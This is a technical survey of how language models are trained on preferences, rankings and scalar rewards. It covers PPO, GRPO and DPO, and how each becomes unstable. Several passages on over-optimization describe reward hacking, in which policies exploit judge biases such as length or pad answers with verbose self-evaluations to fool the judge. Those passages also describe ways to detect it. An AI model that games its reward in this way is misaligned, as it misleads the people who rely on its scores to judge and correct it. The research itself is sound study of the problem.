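# Training language models on critiques and rankings instead of scalar rewards, and the effect on stability

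## How preference training turns judgements into numbers, and how it becomes unstable

Preference training uses judgements of a language model's answers, made by people or by another model, to change how it answers. Before this stage, a developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks, and preference training supplies that tendency. The usual procedure reduces each judgement to a single number, the scalar reward, and adjusts the model so that its answers receive higher rewards.

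Some researchers train instead on critiques, which are written comments on what is right or wrong with an answer, or on rankings, which order answers without scoring them. They do so partly to make training more stable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) called the usual procedure complex and often unstable in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and many later papers open with a similar complaint. Judging this complaint requires a fairly detailed understanding of the procedure and a measurable definition of "unstable".

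### From comparisons to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known version of the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of the next token. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter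 GPT-3.

A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, a ranking of nine contains 36, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 converts such comparisons into scores. It supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that people choose between two answers with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

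where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means that 73% of choices go to the better answer, a gap of 3 means 95%. Fitting the reward model amounts to minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with y_w the answer that the labeler chose and y_l the one that lost.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score on one prompt changes no predicted choice. The comparisons therefore don't ensure that 0.8 on a cooking question means the same as 0.8 on a coding question. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0. The formula also does not distinguish between reasons for disagreement. Labelers in that project agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they split evenly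 over a pair, the fitted gap is zero whether the two answers are equally good or half the labelers want brevity and the other half completeness.

Problems can start while the reward model is being trained. Ouyang and colleagues report that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model "could be unstable", and they used a 6-billion-parameter model instead. When they shuffled all comparisons into one data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. Putting all the comparisons from one prompt into the same update prevented the overfitting.

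### The objective and its exact solution

In the reinforcement learning stage the model under training goes by the name of policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference policy, π_ref. The standard objective, as Rafailov and colleagues write it, is to find the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

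The second term is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy shifts its weight to answers that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient β controls how strongly training discourages this shift. The penalty is useful because the reward model learned from answers like the reference policy's, and its scores mean little for very different ones. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety and prevents a collapse onto single high-scoring answers. Developers often drop the term when a program checks the answers, as in mathematics. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) justifies this on the ground that a rule-based checker stays accurate when the policy drifts.

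The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Written in terms of π_opt, the objective for each prompt is β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π_opt. So the best policy is the reference policy with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

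Suppose the reference policy gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. At β = 1 the optimal policy gives B 23% of the time. At β = 0.25 it gives B 86% of the time, and at β = 0.1 practically always. A weak KL penalty therefore turns a modest difference in score into near certainty, even when that difference is an error in the reward model.

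Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and can't be computed, so in practice training approaches the solution by sampling. Solving the formula for r expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from this expression and trains on ranked pairs without a separate reward model.

### PPO, GRPO and a worked example

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the probability of each token according to its advantage, which is how much better the result was than a baseline. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens with a negative one become less likely. To keep each update small, PPO calculates the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive for further change once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. The baseline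 comes from a value model, typically another network about as large as the policy, which predicts the finished answer's score from an unfinished answer. The value model takes a lot of memory and compute, and it is hard to make its predictions accurate at every token when the reward model gives a score only at the last one.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) made both points and proposed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value model. For each question it samples a group of answers, 64 in that work, and computes

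advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Every token of the answer receives that one advantage. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Groups of four are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
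| 0.80, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.007 | 0, 1.41, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the top row one answer in four is correct, and training pushes the model towards it. The middle row might come from a judge (a language model that scores answers) reading four essays of about the same quality. A difference of a hundredth of a point is very likely noise, and a second reading could well reverse it, yet the advantages are nearly as large as those between a correct answer and a wrong one. In the bottom row the differences are zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero in this case.

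The middle row follows from a general rule derived in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems built from language models. The squared advantages of a group add up to the same total however small the reward differences are. In a group of eight, seven equal rewards and one that is a single grading step higher produce the same advantages as one success and seven failures. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, the damage is limited, because the scaling in groups of eight then varies by a factor of 1.51 at most. Graded scores, which judges usually give on essays, advice or medical explanations, have no such limit. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reaches a matching result for the gradient, the direction and size of each parameter update. Under GRPO's normalization, the gradient's estimation error is at least a noise term divided by the variance of rewards on that prompt, so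 low variance means noisy updates.

### Four things that "stable" can mean

People call a training run unstable for different reasons, and a method can fix one problem without fixing the others. Four signs of stability can each be measured.

| Sign of stability | Symptom of its absence |
|---|---|
| No divergence and no high-variance updates | The size of the gradient jumps from batch to batch, or the reward drops suddenly and stays down |
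| Little spread across random seeds and settings | The same recipe, run again with another seed, ends at a clearly different score |
| Resistance to over-optimization | The training judge's score rises while a stronger, independent judge's score falls |
| No collapse of length, diversity or learning signal | Answers grow longer or more alike without growing better, or ever more groups have equal rewards |

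*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO ("done right") that reduces noisy updates by no longer dividing by the standard deviation. The middle row of the example then yields 0, 0.01, 0 and −0.01, against 0.75 and −0.25 in the top row, so the noise is back to its proper size. The paper objects to the division for a different reason, which is that it gives extra weight to questions the policy almost always or almost never gets right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) equates the size of a group's GRPO update with the group's standard deviation, which for right-or-wrong rewards is greatest at an even split. Without the division, the update scales with the square of the standard deviation, so the division weakens the emphasis on contested questions without reversing it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes GRPO's formula as responding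 most strongly to nearly decided prompts and very little to contested ones, but this is true only of the odd answer out, not of the group as a whole. In a group of eight split seven to one, the odd answer's advantage has a size of 2.65, against 1 for every answer in an even split.

There is little evidence on how much results vary between seeds. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested several GRPO variants on grade-school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 on two seeds, compared with 0.526 for the standard version. The difference between the two seeds, 0.015, is nearly as large as the bigger gain over the standard version, 0.018. The experiment was small, with two seeds and 80 training steps, and all the variants were still improving when it ended. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about claims that a method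 gained one or two percentage points in a single run.

Collapse takes several forms. The learning signal fades as the policy improves, because the policy answers more and more questions correctly every time. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) handles this with a variant called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. A worse problem can arise when the reward combines correctness with a small bonus, such as one for brevity. If all the answers in a group are wrong, only the bonus differs between them, and normalization amplifies that difference to full strength. *EFRame* (2025) points out that training then reinforces a wrong answer for being short, and avoids this by using plain right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible.

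Answers get longer during training for at least two reasons. The first is that reward models' strong predictions, including incorrect ones, tend to follow answer length, as *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found. The second is that the GRPO algorithm divides each answer's loss by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. In the experiments of *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, GRPO kept producing longer answers after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO, whose changes include removing the division by length, limited this growth and made incorrect answers substantially shorter. Replacing scores with critiques could at best remove the cause in the reward model.

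The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that sustained reinforcement learning favours narrow, repetitive patterns over exploratory reasoning. The exact solution above suggests a similar effect, since a small β concentrates the policy on whatever scores highest.

### Over-optimization

The remaining sign has the longest research history. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure how far a policy can chase an imperfect reward model before true quality suffers. Human labels in the necessary quantity cost too much, so they let a reward model of 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges and called its scores gold. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. On those labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a policy against the proxies.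 The gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b as fitted constants, the gold score followed

- R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score;
- R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its peak at d = a/2b. Gao and colleagues fitted it on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, a harder test than most such fits face. They also found that a higher KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, as stopping early would, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. This finding fits poorly with the standard account, though they warn that it could depend heavily on the settings.

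These laws came from reinforcement learning against a reward model, but over-optimization also occurs without one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. These methods train directly on ranked pairs. Retraining the reward model on new judgements each round helps more than removing it. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), this reduces over-optimization, but the improvement begins to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappears entirely.

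*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a limit on how much more data can help. In a simplified model with normally distributed quality, the gain over the reference policy cannot exceed s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, s the spread of true quality, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N random draws from a normal distribution lies only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data; beyond that point the policy risks fitting the proxy's errors. The limit rises slowly with more data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

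A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square-root law explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and a logarithm explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, the logarithm fit that proxy slightly better. The data therefore support steeply diminishing returns more strongly than they support the square-root law in particular. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and left policy training and human preferences to later work.

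Not every flaw in a judge leads to the rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting by its scores does no harm. Errors are dangerous when they correlate with something the policy can produce more of, such as length or confident phrasing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. In this equation, reward hacking (the exploitation of flaws in the reward) occurs when the bias term grows during training.

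Comparing scores from two judges can help detect reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) examines training on rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that a judge checks off and adds up into a reward. Every 20 steps, the study graded the policy's answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. Constant leniency in either judge would shift that judge's whole score curve but could not make one curve rise while the other falls, so a growing divergence signals hacking. The stronger judge can also be wrong, as the paper acknowledges. Written criteria do not prevent hacking either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier observations of models that fooled the judge by padding their answers with verbose self-evaluations.

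A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how reliable it will be once a policy is optimizing against it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reason in writing before their verdict with judges that give only the verdict, using creative writing tasks, for which no checker exists. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often on held-out data, but policies trained against the verdict-only judges usually reached higher gold-rated quality. Accuracy is an equally poor guide for judges trained on written feedback.

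### Complaints against the number, and its defence

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) make three objections to scalar rewards. The main one is that they lose information. A critique that calls one answer redundant but correct and a critique that calls another compact but full of typos may both become a score of 0.8, although the two answers need opposite repairs. It is hard to dispute that the score leaves this information out, but whether including it would make training better or more stable has to be tested.

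Another objection to scalar rewards is that much real feedback is ambiguous. Users mix praise with blame, or write things like "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", and any number assigned to such a remark is arbitrary. The last objection is that rewards become unbalanced when a model trains on many tasks at once, because praise is common on simple mathematics problems and rare on hard programming tasks.

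That last complaint is weaker than it looks, at least against GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, so shifting or stretching the reward scale for any prompt leaves the advantages unchanged. But the same division turned a difference of a hundredth of a point into a full-strength update. The plain formula can't both make scales comparable across tasks and keep updates proportionate to small differences in reward.

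The long-standing reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, supports scalar rewards. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar signal. Luo and colleagues quote it as the view they want to revise. The practical defence of scalar rewards seems stronger to me, partly because it does not depend on whether the hypothesis is true. Averaging twelve noisy scores gives one steadier score, whereas combining twelve critiques requires reading them all. GRPO uses an average as its baseline, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large groups GRPO matches an algorithm that has access to a perfect value function. Numbers are also easy to compare, which best-of-n selection requires, and they fit directly into an objective with a known solution.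 Over-optimization, too, is detected from two curves of scores.

### Taking the number out, or putting it somewhere else

A method described as training without scalar rewards may have removed the number or only moved it to another part of training. In the strict sense, the number is removed only if the policy learns directly from text. The policy can imitate an answer that someone rewrote after a critique, or it can receive the critique as part of its input during training, as in the feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues.

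More often, methods that train on rankings or critiques still use a number somewhere. DPO starts from rankings, but its loss still contains the Bradley-Terry formula, with a reward computed from the policy's own probabilities. Other methods use a score to choose which rewritten answers enter the training set, but leave it out of the loss. Others use critiques to train a judge, which then outputs a score.

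Stability depends partly on where a judgement becomes a number. A filter that runs once, before training, makes a fixed set of mistakes, and the policy can't cause new ones. If a judge instead scores fresh answers at every step, the policy can exploit the judge's mistakes throughout training. A method with no number in its loss may still rely on one at the end, when a developer picks the checkpoint that a judge scores highest, which is best-of-n selection over a small number of checkpoints.

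## Ranked answers without a reward model (direct preference optimization)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of ranked answers, with a single loss function and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues presented it as a stable replacement for training a reward model and then running PPO. Many later ranking methods modify DPO.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

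Under the KL-regularized objective, the best policy is the reference policy with every answer reweighted by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x), which makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

So an answer's reward equals β times the change in its log-probability between the reference policy and the optimal policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, that difference is

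r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log [π_opt(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_opt(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

The term β log Z(x) occurs in both rewards and cancels. Since nobody can compute Z(x), the cancellation is what makes the method practical. The last step puts the policy under training, π, in the place of π_opt and fits it to the labelers' choices exactly as one would fit a reward model. The loss for one pair is

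−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Rafailov and colleagues call β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] the implicit reward of an answer. The earlier example with answers A and B shows that it works as a reward. B's true reward was 1 higher than A's, and at β = 1 the optimal policy raised B's probability from 10% to 23.2%. The implicit rewards are log(0.768/0.9) = −0.16 for A and log(0.232/0.1) = 0.84 for B, so they also differ by exactly 1.

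The absolute values of DPO's implicit rewards differ from the true ones, but this doesn't matter because comparisons don't determine a reward's zero point. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore still uses a reward, but doesn't need a separate network to compute it.

### Reasons to expect stable training

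Given a fixed set of ranked pairs, DPO is ordinary supervised learning. Each training step updates the policy using the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to two stored answers. It samples no new answers, so the training data don't shift as the policy changes. DPO needs only these two models, while PPO needs a reward model and a value model alongside them. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls PPO's four-model arrangement computationally brittle.

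Rafailov and colleagues also argue that DPO removes the need to estimate a baseline for controlling gradient variance. They rewrite PPO's objective to show β log Z(x) explicitly subtracted from the reward. This term doesn't affect which policy is best, but without some such baseline the gradient can have high variance. The usual substitutes have problems too. A learned value model is hard to train, and subtracting the score of one human-written answer amounts to estimating Z(x) from a single sample. DPO doesn't need these substitutes because the term cancels before training begins.

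The gradient of the loss also gives less weight to pairs that the policy already orders correctly. Each pair pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down with a strength of β · σ(−m), where the margin m is the difference between the two implicit rewards. The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is zero, and falls to 0.05 at a margin of 3. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

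All these reasons concern the first sign of stability, which is that training doesn't diverge and updates aren't noisy. They don't show that the policy ends up giving better answers.

### Two outcomes with the same loss

One pair is enough to show the gap. Take β = 0.1 and compare two policies that training might produce.

| | Change in log-probability, preferred answer | Change in log-probability, rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
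|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Policy 1 | +2 | −3 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Policy 2 | −5 | −10 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.47 |

Policy 1 gives the preferred answer about 7 times as often as the reference policy does, while Policy 2 gives it about 148 times less often. Their losses are the same because the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers, and Policy 2 gives the rejected answer about 22,000 times less often. Since the probabilities of all answers sum to one, Policy 2 must give some other answers more often, and the loss does not determine which ones.

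Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls while training reduces the loss. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier work attributed the fall in the preferred answer's probability to long answers, conflicts between training examples or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt gave a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and averaged the results over ten runs. The probability of the preferred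 token fell by at least 0.21 in every setting. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell even more, from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless.

The cause is the way a language model computes a token's raw score, which is the product of the token's vector and a vector that summarizes the prompt. The DPO gradient moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose these vectors had only one coordinate, for agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is +0.2, which moves the prompt's vector towards "Yes". Real vectors have thousands of coordinates,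 but subtracting one answer from a similar one still removes most of what they share, including the meaning that the developer wanted to reinforce.

For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). The score is H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w, where H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer. A higher score predicts more displacement. To test this, they sorted a preference data set by score, took five subsets of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest to the highest scores, and trained on each subset separately. In all models, subsets with higher scores produced more displacement, without exception. Training on the low-scoring pairs even made the preferred answers more likely. The number of edits separating the two answers, which an earlier paper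 had proposed as a warning sign, was not a useful predictor of displacement.

DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests even when the training data favors refusals. Razin and colleagues used it to try to make two chat models refuse such requests more often. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge marked refusals as preferred. Because the models already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, much like "No" and "Never". DPO then reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. These rates are for the training prompts, so the drops were not a failure to generalize. Refusal rates on the test prompts also fell similarly.

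Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the damage. Adding a supervised term that directly rewards the preferred answer also prevented it, but refusal rates rose less. Using up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. A developer who follows this advice discards at least 85% of the comparisons, which is a large loss if people had to make them.

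A fall in the probability of the preferred answers is not always a bad sign, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out that developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on those answers first. This makes them unusually probable under the reference policy, so almost any change from that policy lowers their probability. In that study's summarization experiments, quality improved at first as the preferred answers became less likely, and declined only later. The two results are compatible because a summary has many good alternatives to which probability can move, whereas the main alternative to refusing a harmful request is complying with it.

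### Over-optimization without a judge to exploit

Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline late in one of their 2023 training runs and asked whether it was over-optimization. A year later, Rafailov and a largely different team investigated this in the scaling-law study. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three losses, each at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human ones at four points during training and again at the end.

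DPO's loss, −log σ(m), keeps falling as the margin m grows, so training always favors widening the gap between a pair. SLiC's loss, max(0, 1 − m), is zero once the margin reaches 1, so widening it further has no benefit. IPO's loss, (m − 1)², rises again when the margin exceeds 1, so training brings the margin back toward 1.

All three losses showed the familiar pattern in which the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference policy. With a small β, which permits large movements, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the preference pairs and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimize almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy and was less prone to over-optimization, with little or no decline in the largest model. SLiC did about as well as DPO, so a loss that stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected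 answers once it reaches a set size doesn't seem to prevent over-optimization.

Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly was clearly related to the win rate. The loss could fall smoothly while the model got worse for three quarters of the run, so a stable loss is weak evidence of stable quality in DPO.

Length is only part of the problem. According to earlier work that the study cites, DPO keeps making answers longer after their quality has stopped improving. In smaller models, an answer's length explained more of the variation in its implicit reward. But correcting for length did not remove the hump, and may have made it worse.

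Over-optimization occurs in PPO because the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. DPO has no reward model, and the study's explanation for over-optimization there is that the loss does not fully determine the policy. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference policy gives the first two equally often, and one labeler prefers the first to the second while another prefers the reverse. The loss is then lowest when the policy gives those two equal probability. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 achieve this, but so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, although nobody has judged the third answer.

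DPO can fail even when the labels don't conflict. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers, in which the first is preferred to the second and the reference policy never produces the third. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss. PPO could not arrive at this policy, because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy currently produces and would be infinite if it produced the third answer. DPO's derivation includes the same penalty but assumes the exact optimum over all answers, while in practice the loss controls the policy only on the stored pairs.

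Wrong labels add to the difficulty. The *Technical Survey* argues that one mislabelled pair can drive the implicit reward towards infinity, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. It contrasts this with reward models whose scores are bounded, but that applies only to some reward models, since the standard design ends in a linear layer, which has no upper limit either. A better argument for a separate reward model is that it can average over many noisy comparisons before the policy trains on its scores.

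The largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4 was the only judge of quality. The problem lessened as model size increased, so it may be milder in larger models.

### DPO against PPO

The original comparison clearly favoured DPO over PPO. In one task, models continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure exactly how reward varied with KL divergence from the reference policy. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward. On Reddit posts, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones in about 61% of GPT-4's judgements, and PPO's did in 57%. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the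 win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

DPO was also much less sensitive than PPO to the sampling temperature, which sets how random each answer is. At high temperatures, PPO's summaries could become as poor as the untuned model's. This robustness is useful when people use the finished model, but it is only weak evidence of how much results vary between training runs.

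Comparisons between DPO and PPO depend heavily on the quality of the PPO baseline. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues took a publicly available PPO model and could find no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat an untuned Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO. Later comparisons that put more work into PPO favored it. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found PPO superior after careful tuning. It also cites *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which found an improvement of 8% from better preference data and 2.5% from switching from DPO to PPO. The review puts the cost of PPO training at four to eight times that of the direct methods.

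Newer results make the choice of algorithm look less important still, with one exception. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trained the same small models with several methods and scored them in eight categories, including mathematics, coding and writing. The averages for two of the models were:

| Model | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
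| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.94 | 4.69 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.23 | 6.36 | 6.62 | 2.12 |

PPO scores 0.24 higher than DPO on one model and 0.22 lower on another, and the two differ by 0.02 on a third. One would expect such reversals if the methods were about equally good and the differences were noise. On SmolLM-3B, only PPO improved on the starting model.

The exception is ORPO, which trains on ranked pairs without a reference policy. It did as well as DPO on SmolLM-3B, but Llama-3.2-3B collapsed, with low scores in all eight categories. One result isn't enough to tell whether the method or its settings were at fault. But it shows that a model can collapse even when trained with a supervised loss on fixed pairs, and that a recipe can work on one model and fail on another of the same size.

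*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as a default variant. SimPO scores each answer by its average log-probability per token instead of comparing it with the reference policy, which removes an advantage of long answers. It also requires the preferred answer to win by a fixed margin. The review states that SimPO consistently outperforms DPO. In the table above, it does so for Llama-3.2-3B but not for SmolLM-3B. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes another variant, CPO, and reports a win rate of 25.15% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.60% for DPO. That difference is too small to establish an improvement without repeated runs. CPO's 3.7-point lead over DPO on the harder Arena-Hard benchmark is more substantial.

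GRPO has joined PPO as the usual alternative to DPO, but at least one team chose DPO over GRPO for stability. *StatLLaMA* (2026) describes training a language model for statistics. The team tried three GRPO configurations, judged the method unstable and complex, and obtained a much more favourable profile with DPO. This is useful evidence of what happens in a small project, but it is a loose comparison because the team tried both methods on only one of the starting models.

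### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

Most comparisons of DPO with PPO change both the loss and the source of the training answers, so if PPO does better, either difference could be the reason. PPO learns from answers that the current policy has just generated, while DPO learns from stored ones. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* draws this distinction between online and offline data.

The original recipe for DPO sampled both answers from the reference policy, so the pairs resembled the policy's own outputs at the start of training. In practice, people often reuse public data sets of answers from other models. For this case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which narrows the mismatch between the policy and the data. The mismatch widens again during DPO training as the policy moves away from the stored answers.

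Guo and colleagues (2024) separated the two differences by giving DPO fresh data. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes their method, called online AI feedback. At each training step, two answers are sampled from the current policy, a language model picks the better one, and the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss is applied to the pair. This directly addresses the undetermined part of the problem, because if probability drifts to an answer that hasn't been judged, the policy will soon produce that answer and the judge can reject it.

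The remedy gives up part of DPO's appeal because training again requires sampling and a judge, whose errors the policy can learn to exploit, though it still needs no value model. Work on likelihood displacement suggests another possible problem, since two answers from the same policy tend to be alike, and the pairs that damaged refusal training came from the models themselves. Human-labelled answers from a varied set of other models caused no displacement. Repeated sampling might correct the damage in later rounds, but Razin and colleagues generated their pairs only once, so their experiment doesn't test this.

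A judge that reads every new answer could give a score as easily as a preference. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI judge's scores agreed with human opinion more often than its direct choices between two answers did. The paper's method fine-tunes the policy on its own answers, giving more weight to those that scored well, and the paper reports that it outperformed both online AI feedback and online reinforcement learning. The researchers had an interest in the outcome because they developed the method, but the result is evidence against the idea that a ranking is always the safer form of judgement. A choice between two answers contains one bit of information, while scores can also show how far apart the answers are.

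### From pairs to lists

Labelers often rank more than two answers at a time, because they then need to read the prompt only once. The simplest way to use such a ranking is to break it into pairs. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) compares three ways to do this: pairing the best answer with the worst, pairing the best with each of the others, and using every possible pair. For eight answers, these give 1, 7 and 28 pairs.

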